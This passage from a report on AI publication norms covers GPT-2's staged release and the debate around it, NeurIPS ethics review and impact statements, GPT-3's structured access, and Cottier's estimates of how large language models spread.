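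A second complaint was that nobody could check the results without the training code and data. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, added that withholding the model left defenders unable to prepare. OpenAI had offered his group access to a demonstration of a smaller version, without the weights. This was too little for their planned research, so they built their own model. The Brown students also started replicating GPT-2 after failing to get access.

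Later evidence weakens Zellers's claim that a model which writes fake text is also the best tool for detecting it. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that does not write text, consistently beat one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity. To train such a detector, researchers need plenty of GPT-2's output but not its weights, and OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 samples for each version and setting in May. The weights would, however, let researchers test how the model behaves after further training.

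The delay also disadvantaged ordinary users. In a case study summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Newman mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 in 24 hours to write scientific abstracts, and who might have done so earlier if OpenAI had released everything at once. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that a developer who chooses the early testers can favour friendly ones. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead, so that testers need not fear losing access after an unflattering result.

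Salesforce researchers Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) objected to restraint by developers altogether. In *Pretrained AI Models*, they argued that self-regulation by the people who build these models is inadequate and that a model's effects depend largely on what later users do with it. The same team released CTRL, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Their argument also does not explain why developers should give up the one decision they do control, which is whether to release the model.

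OpenAI's defenders cared more about the precedent than about GPT-2. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, credited OpenAI with starting a discussion the field needed, whether or not this model was dangerous enough to withhold. Publication is irreversible, which favours waiting when the harm is uncertain. Crootof warned that this reasoning could also justify withholding almost anything, and that a company might cite safety to hide a commercial motive. As a safeguard, Crootof suggested that developers say openly what a system can do and why they are restricting it, so that others can judge their reasons.

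Clark became more cautious about such reasoning. In a 2024 reflection on GPT-2 quoted by Willison (2024), he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 proposal that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides had borrowed from software security. OpenAI took its term "responsible disclosure", and critics took the arguments that secrecy is a poor defence and that openness helps people prepare. Gokaslan pointed out that delays in software security often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those lessons apply to AI at all. Their argument has five premises:

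1. Publishing a result can help both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which side gains more.
2. People gain nothing from a publication if they would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or by getting it from someone else.
3. They also gain nothing if they cannot understand and apply it.
4. Defenders benefit only if an effective fix is possible and someone works on it.
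5. A fix protects people only if it spreads, which depends on its cost and on whether one organisation can apply it for everyone.

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what is released, because using a new idea takes more skill than using code or weights. GPT-2's weights, for example, would probably help a spam business that employs a decent programmer. A state agency could train its own model, and an unskilled troll would have to wait for somebody to build an easy interface.

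Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the common argument that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish. Shevlane and Dafoe instead ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. This answers the argument in principle, but a developer acting alone must still expect others to break the rule, as happened with GPT-2.

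Software flaws meet the conditions for helpful disclosure unusually well. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, and the maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Other fields meet these conditions less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing a design for uranium centrifuges would not help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

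Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which a software update can't change.

Large platforms such as Facebook gain little from a published paper on generating fake text, because they employ many AI researchers and could probably work out a defence without it. Small-time propagandists and spammers gain more, since few of them could build the model themselves. Detectors offer limited protection. The Grover team found that after they filtered out the texts their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, and an attacker who has the detector can do the same filtering. Warning the public can also do harm, because people who learn to distrust fake text may also distrust true reports.

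On these points, publishing a text generator favours attackers, at least slightly. But platforms already catch much automated abuse by looking at how accounts behave, regardless of what they post, and can apply that defence centrally, much as a software company does. This makes fake text less dangerous than the argument implies, though it doesn't make publication more useful to defenders, because the defence works without access to the model.

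Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

### What nine months of delay achieved

Shevlane estimates that without staged release, a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 four to seven months earlier. The Brown release came after a little over six months, which is within that range. OpenAI's schedule lasted 264 days, so for the last 75 of them anyone could get such a model elsewhere. The delay depended on other developers' cooperation, but Solaiman and colleagues say that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had got.

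Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no clear misuse of the smaller versions, but this is equally consistent with the caution having worked and with the model never having been very useful to wrongdoers. Solaiman and colleagues expected the process to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills, and found that the threat from the least skilled was less immediate than they had feared. They set no credibility score or level of misuse that would have stopped the next release, so it is hard to tell how much the tests influenced the schedule.

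The delay gave people time to study the model, and several laboratories copied the approach. The delay could not have lasted much longer, because the model was so cheap to train. Willison (2024) reports in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 a programmer could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20.

### How the meaning of "staged release" changed

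In 2019, each stage of GPT-2's release was a set of weights that anyone could download, and OpenAI had to judge each model's risks partly from the behaviour of a weaker one. It used the same approach in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Users found that CLIP could guide other programs in generating pictures, which OpenAI had not foreseen. A staff member told Shevlane that the discovery was informing OpenAI's thinking about release.

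By then OpenAI had turned to hosted access for GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. One employee described this to Shevlane as "unfinished business from GPT-2". Hosted access let outside researchers test the model without receiving a copy that might leak. In 2022 Stable Diffusion's developer planned to combine the two methods by offering hosted access first and the weights later, but the leak cut the first stage short.

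For models whose weights stay private, "staged release" now usually means letting a small group use the hosted model and then admitting more people. The early users test the same model that everyone else will get, rather than a weaker version, though the developer may hold back some functions at first, such as further training. There is no agreed number of stages or length of time between them, and Solaiman notes that serious research on a model's social effects can take anything from weeks to years.

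## NeurIPS impact statements and proposals for review before publication

OpenAI decided for itself when GPT-2 was safe to release. Peer reviewers could in principle provide an outside check on such decisions, although they have not traditionally been asked to judge harm. Between 2018 and 2021 several groups proposed that they should be, and in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began testing the idea. Its new checks led authors to improve some papers but stopped very few.

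### Three proposals

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons. It proposed several mechanisms as questions for further study, without recommending any outright.

One proposal from Brundage and colleagues was to assess risks before publication in areas of special concern, such as AI for hacking. Researchers would consider what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. Computer security researchers already do something similar when they publish proof that an attack is possible without releasing a fully working version.

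Another proposal was selective sharing, in which researchers would give sensitive results only to organisations that had good security or agreed to random inspections. If the group found no danger in wider release, it would publish. An institution could also hold a paper back but record who made the discovery first, which would remove one of the main reasons researchers give for posting preprints early.

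A month later, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *It's Time to Do Something*, proposed a change that many reviewers could make immediately, which was to insist that papers and grant applications discuss likely harms as well as benefits, with evidence for both. As a first rule of thumb, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of a grant application if the project would probably do more harm than good, since taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. But they thought conferences should still publish a finished paper of this kind. Researchers who repeatedly chose harmful projects would instead find it harder to get jobs or promotion.

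*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), by the Partnership on AI, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, proposed that a separate panel of experts from several fields decide whether a paper was too risky to publish as it stood. Ordinary reviewers would check only whether authors had discussed the consequences properly. The panel would first look for compromises, such as removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

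| Proposal | Who acts | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Researchers, perhaps with a trusted group | Assess the risk, then publish fully, partly or only within the group | Before publication |
| Hecht and colleagues | Reviewers of papers and grants | Require a discussion of harms; oppose harmful grants | At application or submission |
| Partnership on AI | Authors | Report their motivation, likely consequences and computing power used | When writing the paper |
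| Partnership on AI | Research leaders | Discuss consequences with staff; praise people who identify risks | From the first idea onwards |
| Partnership on AI | Conferences and journals | Check the authors' discussion; send risky papers to a separate panel | Before acceptance |

The Partnership on AI warned the panel not to rely only on the risks that authors report. If an honest account could get a paper rejected, authors would have a reason to leave out the worst risks. Criminals can also get ideas from an honest account, so a conference might require one for review and remove parts of it before publication. Reporting computing power helps outsiders judge who could afford to copy a model, but it also gives that information to anyone planning to copy it.

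### The 2020 impact statement

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to include a section on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but that the conference did not reject papers because of the statement alone.

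Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. The conference chairs, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), said they recruited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness. These reviewers assessed only the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic data. Ethics may not have been the only reason for the four rejections, since NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022).

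A small survey in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) found that more than 75% of researchers who had submitted a paper believed NeurIPS did not consider the impact statements at all. Almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

Prunkl and colleagues suggest that researchers, who know the limits of their own systems, could use impact statements to warn policymakers of a problem before a product reaches the market. But good statements are difficult to write. They describe an earlier experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered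 larger effects had worked with specialists from other disciplines.

Ashurst and colleagues collected the NeurIPS statements into a dataset for *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), so that other conferences and funders could learn from them. By then, the conference's chairs had replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist covering social impact, reproducibility, transparency and research ethics, saying that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly. NeurIPS (2021) also issued ethics guidelines, with questions for authors such as whether their data contained personal information.

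### What ethics reviewers found in 2021

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021 and recruited 105 ethics reviewers. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by the organisers Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), says they wanted to prompt reflection rather than police submissions. They therefore sought ethics reviews for all flagged papers, including those likely to fail on technical grounds.

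NAACL, a conference on language and computing, introduced a similar process that year with a committee of 36 (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*).

| Conference | Papers referred for ethics review | Accepted on conditions | Finally rejected after ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 7 | 1 (one of the 7) |

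The 265 papers made up about 3% of the 9,122 submissions to NeurIPS in 2021. All eight conditionally accepted papers eventually appeared. The organisers rejected the ninth because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the final deadline. These figures exclude a new track for datasets, where reviewers flagged ten papers and the conference rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

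Reviewers raised concerns about harmful uses for only about a fifth of the flagged papers (52). They flagged almost as many for privacy and security (51) and for research integrity (47), and some papers for more than one reason. Many of the problems concerned how researchers had done the work, such as collecting data without people's consent or using a dataset that its creators had withdrawn.

Some of the problems involved the spread of capabilities. They included programs that could generate fake text, faces or voices, and attacks on publicly deployed AI systems that researchers had not properly disclosed to the organisations responsible. In many cases the ethics reviewers asked only for a fuller discussion in the paper. In others they asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could get the data and code. Unlike a longer discussion, limits on data and code could slow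 someone who wanted to copy the work.

The process was also inconsistent. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it about 13% of the time.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. The published percentages imply that when two of them assessed the same flagged paper, both saw a problem in 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. Some reviewers had flagged papers merely for presenting results badly. Others had failed to flag papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers found late in the process through a keyword search.

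Ordinary decisions about quality are inconsistent too. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on whether to accept them in 23% of cases. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so out of 100 papers each committee would accept about 25, including 11 or 12 that the other would reject. Repeating the review would therefore replace nearly half of the accepted papers.

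This inconsistency makes peer review a weak barrier to publishing dangerous results. An author can submit a rejected paper to another conference, where reviewers may not notice the problem. It can also delay careful authors' papers over a concern that most reviewers would not share.

### The checklist and the strain on reviewers

NeurIPS published a formal code of ethics before its 2023 review process. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI to assess whether research is reproducible, includes a completed copy of the conference's checklist, which shows how NeurIPS now applies the code. The checklist asks whether the research follows the code, and authors who answer no must explain why. It also asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *ARA* answers yes to both questions, with a justification of one sentence for the first and two for the second. A yes to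 the second question does not show that authors have reduced the possible harms they discuss.

Reviewers have more papers to read each year. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77%. These figures imply that submissions grew about 23%, from about 10,800 to 13,300. The growth has probably continued, given the rise in arXiv submissions.

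*ARA* describes human peer review as increasingly overwhelmed and discusses reviewers' growing use of language models. Checking papers for potential harms adds to reviewers' work. In 2021, ethics reviewers found that they often had to read a whole paper to judge whether its authors had considered the risks, and had little time to do so. The Partnership on AI noted that year that researchers have more to gain from writing papers than from reviewing them.

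Automation could help flag papers with ethical problems. Samy Bengio and colleagues, who ran keyword searches late in the process, recommended that future organisers search all submissions systematically for common ethical problems. Language models could improve such a search, for example by recognising a paper on voice imitation that doesn't use the expected words. But a search for common problems may still miss a new kind of danger, and people would have to decide what to do about the papers it finds.

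### What researchers wanted

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading AI conference. The survey ran in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it.

Of these respondents, 59% agreed that research institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). The question described this review as serious, well-informed discussions of the ethics of publishing, held within companies, universities and government bodies. It did not cover whether a conference should be able to block a paper, so the 59% does not show support for that.

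Each respondent also rated how openly researchers should share three of seven parts of their work, on a scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a general description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest option, compared with 22% for the trained model. Respondents also thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed account of their methods. On average, they thought researchers should be encouraged but not required to share code, training data and trained models. These norms would slow opportunists more than rival laboratories, because opportunists usually need the finished model.

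Researchers in universities and companies gave similar answers about sharing. However, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they had less influential publication records on average. The survey also predates the NeurIPS experiment, so it cannot show how researchers felt once they had to write impact statements.

### Objections to review by conferences

By the time authors submit a paper to a conference, they have finished the research and may have posted it on arXiv. NeurIPS can ask them to change the conference version, but people may have already read the preprint. Hecht and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and asked journalists to question researchers about the harms of work that had not been peer reviewed. Such questions could embarrass the authors, but they might also draw more attention to the method.

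Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to predict harm. An expert in training language models may know little about how fraudsters or propagandists operate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, proposed a scoring system in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) to make such judgements more systematic. Reviewers would rate the likelihood of each type of harm from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for the harm's severity and add up the results. If the average across reviewers exceeded a set limit, the paper would face rejection, further review or stricter conditions.

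Suppose fraud has a weight of 8 and loss of privacy a weight of 3. One reviewer rates their likelihood at 4 and 1, giving a weighted score of 35. Another rates them at 1 and 2, giving 14. The average is 24.5, so the paper passes if the limit is 25, even though one reviewer thought fraud was likely. Scores make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't make up for missing expertise, and an average can hide the kind of disagreement that was common at NeurIPS.

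Without agreed standards, a committee may publish a disputed paper with a warning. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used thousands of people's browsers, without their knowledge, to test access to websites. After a long debate, the conference published it with a statement at the top about the ethical concerns.

A political objection to review before publication is that reviewers could suppress research in the name of safety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute supported stricter norms, but warned that they could lead to gatekeeping and exclude people who already have little influence in the field. Researchers in countries where AI research is new might not know the rules. As a safeguard, the institute suggested publishing a list of rejected papers with the reasons for each decision. This would help expose bias, but malicious readers could also use the list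 to find research that experts considered too dangerous to publish.

Strict rules might also drive risky research out of the formal publication system, so that fewer experts would examine it. The institute thought this unlikely to be a large problem because researchers need respected publications to advance their careers. This argument is weaker in AI than in many fields because preprints can also advance a career.

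Rules about safety and openness can also conflict. Partnership on AI gives the example of a team that withholds its training data to prevent misuse and has its paper rejected by a conference that requires authors to publish their data. Conferences could avoid this by allowing exceptions, and at least one journal has restricted access to a paper's data on safety grounds.

### Earlier review by funders and laboratories

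Several critics of conference review want research proposals to be reviewed for potential harm before the work begins. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes such a process at Stanford University. Its creators considered conference requirements worthwhile but too late, because researchers have already chosen their data, models and evaluation methods by then. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar et al., 2022) reports that Stanford requires AI researchers who apply for funding to identify any risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them.

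Reviewing research at the planning stage fills a gap left by university ethics boards, which mainly protect people who take part in experiments and pay less attention to what others may later do with the results. Changing a plan is also easier than withdrawing a finished paper. A team could choose a less sensitive dataset, or decide from the start to share a model only with approved researchers.

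Funding review has limits too. Nobody knows a project's results when it begins, and a model may turn out to have abilities its developers did not expect, as CLIP did. A company that pays for its own research also does not need to apply for a grant, so a university's review does not cover it.

Laboratories can fill part of that gap by reviewing their own work. An internal reviewer can follow a project from the first idea to publication and see details that never appear in the paper. The Partnership on AI suggested quick approval for low-risk work, since staff would be more likely to avoid a slow process. Smaller organisations may still struggle to afford a thorough review, and young researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish everything.

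Internal reviewers also work for an organisation with a stake in the decision. A company may want to publish an advance to improve its reputation, or keep it secret from competitors, and either motive can distort its judgement of the risks. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked anyone who adopts new restrictions to explain them publicly. However, the Partnership on AI found in 2021 that companies rarely published details of their internal reviews, so outsiders often could not tell whether the reviews covered harm to society at all.

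## GPT-3 and the value of its published details to imitators

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, about half a year after it finished releasing GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described in detail how it had trained the model but did not release the weights. Other developers then tried to build their own versions, and their experience gives some idea of how much time and money a published method saves an imitator.

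### What OpenAI published and what it kept

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could often perform a new task from a few examples in the user's text, without further training. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4%, against a previous record of 68%. The team also trained seven smaller versions and found that performance improved smoothly as they used more computation. This suggested to rivals that spending more on the same design would keep improving performance.

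The paper also included many details that an engineer could copy. It listed the number of layers and other dimensions of all eight models. It gave the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights), the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and the schedule for adjusting both. Brown and colleagues explained how they filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, and reported what share of the training text came from each of five sources.

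OpenAI did not release the training code or the text collection. Brown and colleagues identified two of the five sources, which together made up 16% of the training mix, only as Books1 and Books2. They also wrote very little about how they divided the model among many chips, which is one of the harder engineering problems. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, notes that other researchers had to spend time working this out.

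Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that waiting was stressful because a competitor might publish first.

### Hosted access and "structured access"

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to selected customers through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, most small organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. OpenAI repeated the reasons about research funding and misuse in a later comment to a US government agency.

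Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the customer would deal with misuse. The company was especially wary of tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. Microsoft got broader terms in September 2020, when OpenAI agreed to license GPT-3 for Microsoft's own products, according to an announcement quoted in a forum post.

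*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops a general theory of such arrangements. A trained model is both information people can copy and a tool they can use, and a developer that hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system.

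Withholding part of the information rarely achieves this, because no amount of information allows only the good uses. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could then use the model without restriction, while those who didn't could not use it at all. Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access either, since the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks and anyone could modify them.

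Structured access needs two sets of controls. One set governs who may use the model and for what, for example by vetting customers or setting rules for each type of application. The other limits people's ability to modify or reproduce the model, for example by keeping the weights secret, guarding against theft and restricting requests to hinder distillation.

OpenAI extensively controlled the use of GPT-3, but it had published much of what a rival needed to reproduce the model, so the main remaining protection was the cost of training. Shevlane, quoted by Cottier, reports that some researchers considered the paper more dangerous than the model, because it showed the whole field what could be gained from scale.

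One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that a central organisation could host models for many developers. Free downloads also distribute power less evenly than they seem to, because people can use a model as they like but have no say over how others use it, and some tools mainly help those who already have authority. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. These are good reasons to put structured access under outside supervision, but OpenAI set its own rules for GPT-3. Tens of thousands of people applied to its academic access programme, which began with very few places.

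### Cottier's study of nine models

In a 2022 project for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models. The project introduced the term "diffusion cascade".

In *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, Cottier defined a "GPT-3-like" model as one that predicts text piece by piece, uses its whole network for every prediction, and was trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations on an amount of data suited to its size. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Seven of the nine models met the definition. Cottier included the other two, PanGu-α from China and GPT-NeoX-20B from EleutherAI, as attempts that fell short.

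To find cases, Cottier searched an existing database of AI models and asked people in the field. The project took about 500 hours, including interviews or emails with some 30 experts, of whom about 17 had experience with large language models. Cottier made personal estimates of how long a project would have taken if OpenAI had published more or less, because no document could show this. Each estimate has a range that Cottier thought was 90% likely to contain the true value, based on judgment rather than a statistical sample.

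| What was published or missing | Who it affected | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | Saved 8% of computing cost, about $440,000 | 1% to 20%; $68,000 to $1.6 million |
| Training code (missing) | GPT-NeoX-20B team | Cost two months | One to six months |
| Training code (missing) | Meta's OPT-175B team | Cost two weeks | One to six weeks |
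| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (missing) | GPT-NeoX-20B team | Cost four weeks | One to ten weeks |

Missing code delayed EleutherAI more than Meta because Meta had more engineers and more experience. EleutherAI's volunteers also worked part-time, so the same amount of work took them more months.

*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) states that EleutherAI relied on GPT-3's published settings because testing many settings on a model with 20 billion parameters was impractical. EleutherAI took the batch size from the largest GPT-3 model and chose a learning rate between those of the 13-billion version (1.0 × 10⁻⁴) and the 175-billion version (0.6 × 10⁻⁴). The paper prints the chosen rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is outside that range and is probably a misprint for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. An imitator who copied the printed number would train with steps a tenth of the intended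 size.

Cottier gives inconsistent estimates of how much time this saved EleutherAI. The estimate is two weeks in the detailed analysis, with a range of zero to six weeks, but one month in the summary, with a range of zero to three months.

### How 8% becomes $440,000

Cottier's calculation begins with the share of computing that a developer spends on finding good settings.

1. Cottier's own guess was 35% of the project's total computing cost. A researcher at an industry laboratory suggested about 10%. Cottier gave the researcher's figure three times the weight: (3 × 10% + 35%) ÷ 4 ≈ 16%.
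2. Without GPT-3's settings, imitators could have started from those of other published models. Cottier therefore halved the saving, to 8%.
3. Cottier put the computing cost of OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, at about $6 million. The final training run accounted for $1.7 million, and the rest went on trial runs and other tests.
4. Multiplying the two gives 8% × $6 million = $480,000.

The published figure of $440,000 comes from combining the full ranges, which probably explains the difference. The two low ends give 1% of $4 million, or $40,000, and the two high ends give 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. Cottier's range is narrower because the two low values are unlikely to occur together, as are the two high values.

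The answer depends heavily on the first step, which combines one person's intuition with one expert's rough guess. Using the expert's figure alone would reduce the saving to 5%, or $300,000.

The saving was also small because GPT-3 was mostly an enlarged GPT-2, so its settings contained few new ideas. Some publications save imitators far more. In March 2022, DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier calculates that this finding would let a developer match GPT-3's predicted accuracy with about 15 billion parameters and two-thirds less computation.

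### Why details counted for more than late weights

Developers published the designs and training settings of all nine models. The weights of comparable models became available much later, if at all. Meta released OPT-175B to approved researchers 23 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. DeepMind had already trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, and Google announced an even better one, PaLM, in April 2022.

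A company cannot learn how to build a larger model from the weights of an older one, and the leading companies already had their own training code. Cottier was 90% confident that code released this late would speed up the development of their future models by no more than a month. He estimated that wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model, sped up progress in adapting models to practical tasks by about two weeks.

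For people who want to use a model, the weights matter much more. Cottier calculated that generating 150 million English words in a day would cost about $240 in rented computing with BLOOM, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. The BLOOM user would need a capable programmer but would not have to follow OpenAI's rules.

Publicity about GPT-3 probably helped its closest rivals more than its published details did. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company had already started scaling up its models, but that GPT-3 gave it an extra push.

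Excitement about GPT-3 grew most after the paper had appeared, when people with API access posted examples on Twitter. By hosting the model, OpenAI therefore protected the weights but also publicized what the model could do. Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and any inside knowledge. But if the estimates are roughly right, publishing the same results without the settings would have slowed OpenAI's strongest rivals only slightly.

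### Why skill and computing power were tighter limits

The main obstacles to copying GPT-3 were computing and skill, not data or published ideas. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, and 31 times as much as it would cost to collect the raw training text. Salaries understate the importance of skill, because few people had ever trained a model this large.

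Skill also reduces the amount of computing a team has to buy. Cottier expressed this in a simple model:

total computing cost = R × K × D ÷ U

R is what the final training run would cost at the normal rental price if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. For GPT-3 on 2022 hardware, R was about $0.82 million. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute used in the final run, so failed attempts raise it. D is the fraction of the normal price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

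An expert team that owns its chips and needs few trial runs might have a K of 2, a D of 0.3 and a U of 0.5, and its computing would cost about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents chips at a discount and makes more mistakes might have a K of 5, a D of 0.63 and a U of 0.3, and would pay about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier thought that only the top few laboratories could manage the first case, while the second might need only four people with two years' relevant experience between them. The cost estimate is crude, and Cottier was 70% confident that these conclusions were roughly right.

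EleutherAI had the skill but not the money. Black and colleagues reached 117 trillion operations per second on each chip, about 38% of the maximum and more than the less experienced team in the example. CoreWeave, a new cloud computing company, gave them free computing to test its hardware. Even so, GPT-NeoX-20B was trained with less than a third of the computation used for GPT-3 and performed much worse.

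Black and colleagues also found a mistake in their code too late to restart training. Small tests suggested it did no harm, but a more serious mistake could have wasted most of their computing. Tested public code reduces this risk. The teams behind GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM, a free NVIDIA package for training large models on many chips.

### Openness as a reaction to secrecy

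Three groups released large models in 2022 partly because companies such as OpenAI had kept theirs closed.

| Model | Developer | Released | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research project | July 2022 | Anyone |

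Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to release his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3. Black and colleagues argued that withholding weights was not enough to prevent misuse and mainly stopped outsiders from studying large models, including for safety research. They released the finished weights and copies saved throughout training so that others could see how the model's abilities developed.

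Meta's researchers likewise wrote that restricted access had slowed work on bias and other faults. Anyone could use their training code, but *OPT* (2022) specifies a non-commercial licence for the model. BigScience said that only a few industrial laboratories could fully use large language models and that it wanted to change this. French research agencies gave BigScience computing time worth about €3 million.

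These statements show that secrecy was one motive for building the models, but the models might have been built without it. CoreWeave also wanted to test its chips, and researchers gain prestige from a large public model. Still, there would have been much less reason to copy GPT-3 if OpenAI had released its weights.

Replicating GPT-3 also took a long time. Cottier counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because its average score across 14 tests was about 2% below GPT-3's, which just met the study's threshold. In January 2023 Cottier added that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, people outside OpenAI waited more than 23 months for an open model as good as GPT-3.

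### How far to trust the estimates

Nine language models are a small sample, and other kinds of AI may spread faster. Cottier compared GPT-3 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which needed about a sixth of the computation and ran on newer chips. These differences made it perhaps 36 times cheaper to train, so it is unsurprising that capable image generators spread quickly to smaller companies.

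The study has no control group because nobody can observe a GPT-3 whose developer published the results without the settings. Every estimate of time saved therefore compares a real project with an imagined one. The study also could not include models that companies had kept secret. For example, several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and they may have used their experience to build an equivalent model long before Meta did, without learning anything from the published paper.

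Cottier made nearly all the estimates alone, and he thought greater secrecy among leading developers would be good overall. Outside readers and colleagues challenged parts of the work, but nobody independently repeated the estimates. He acknowledged that many of the conclusions rested on argument and intuition.

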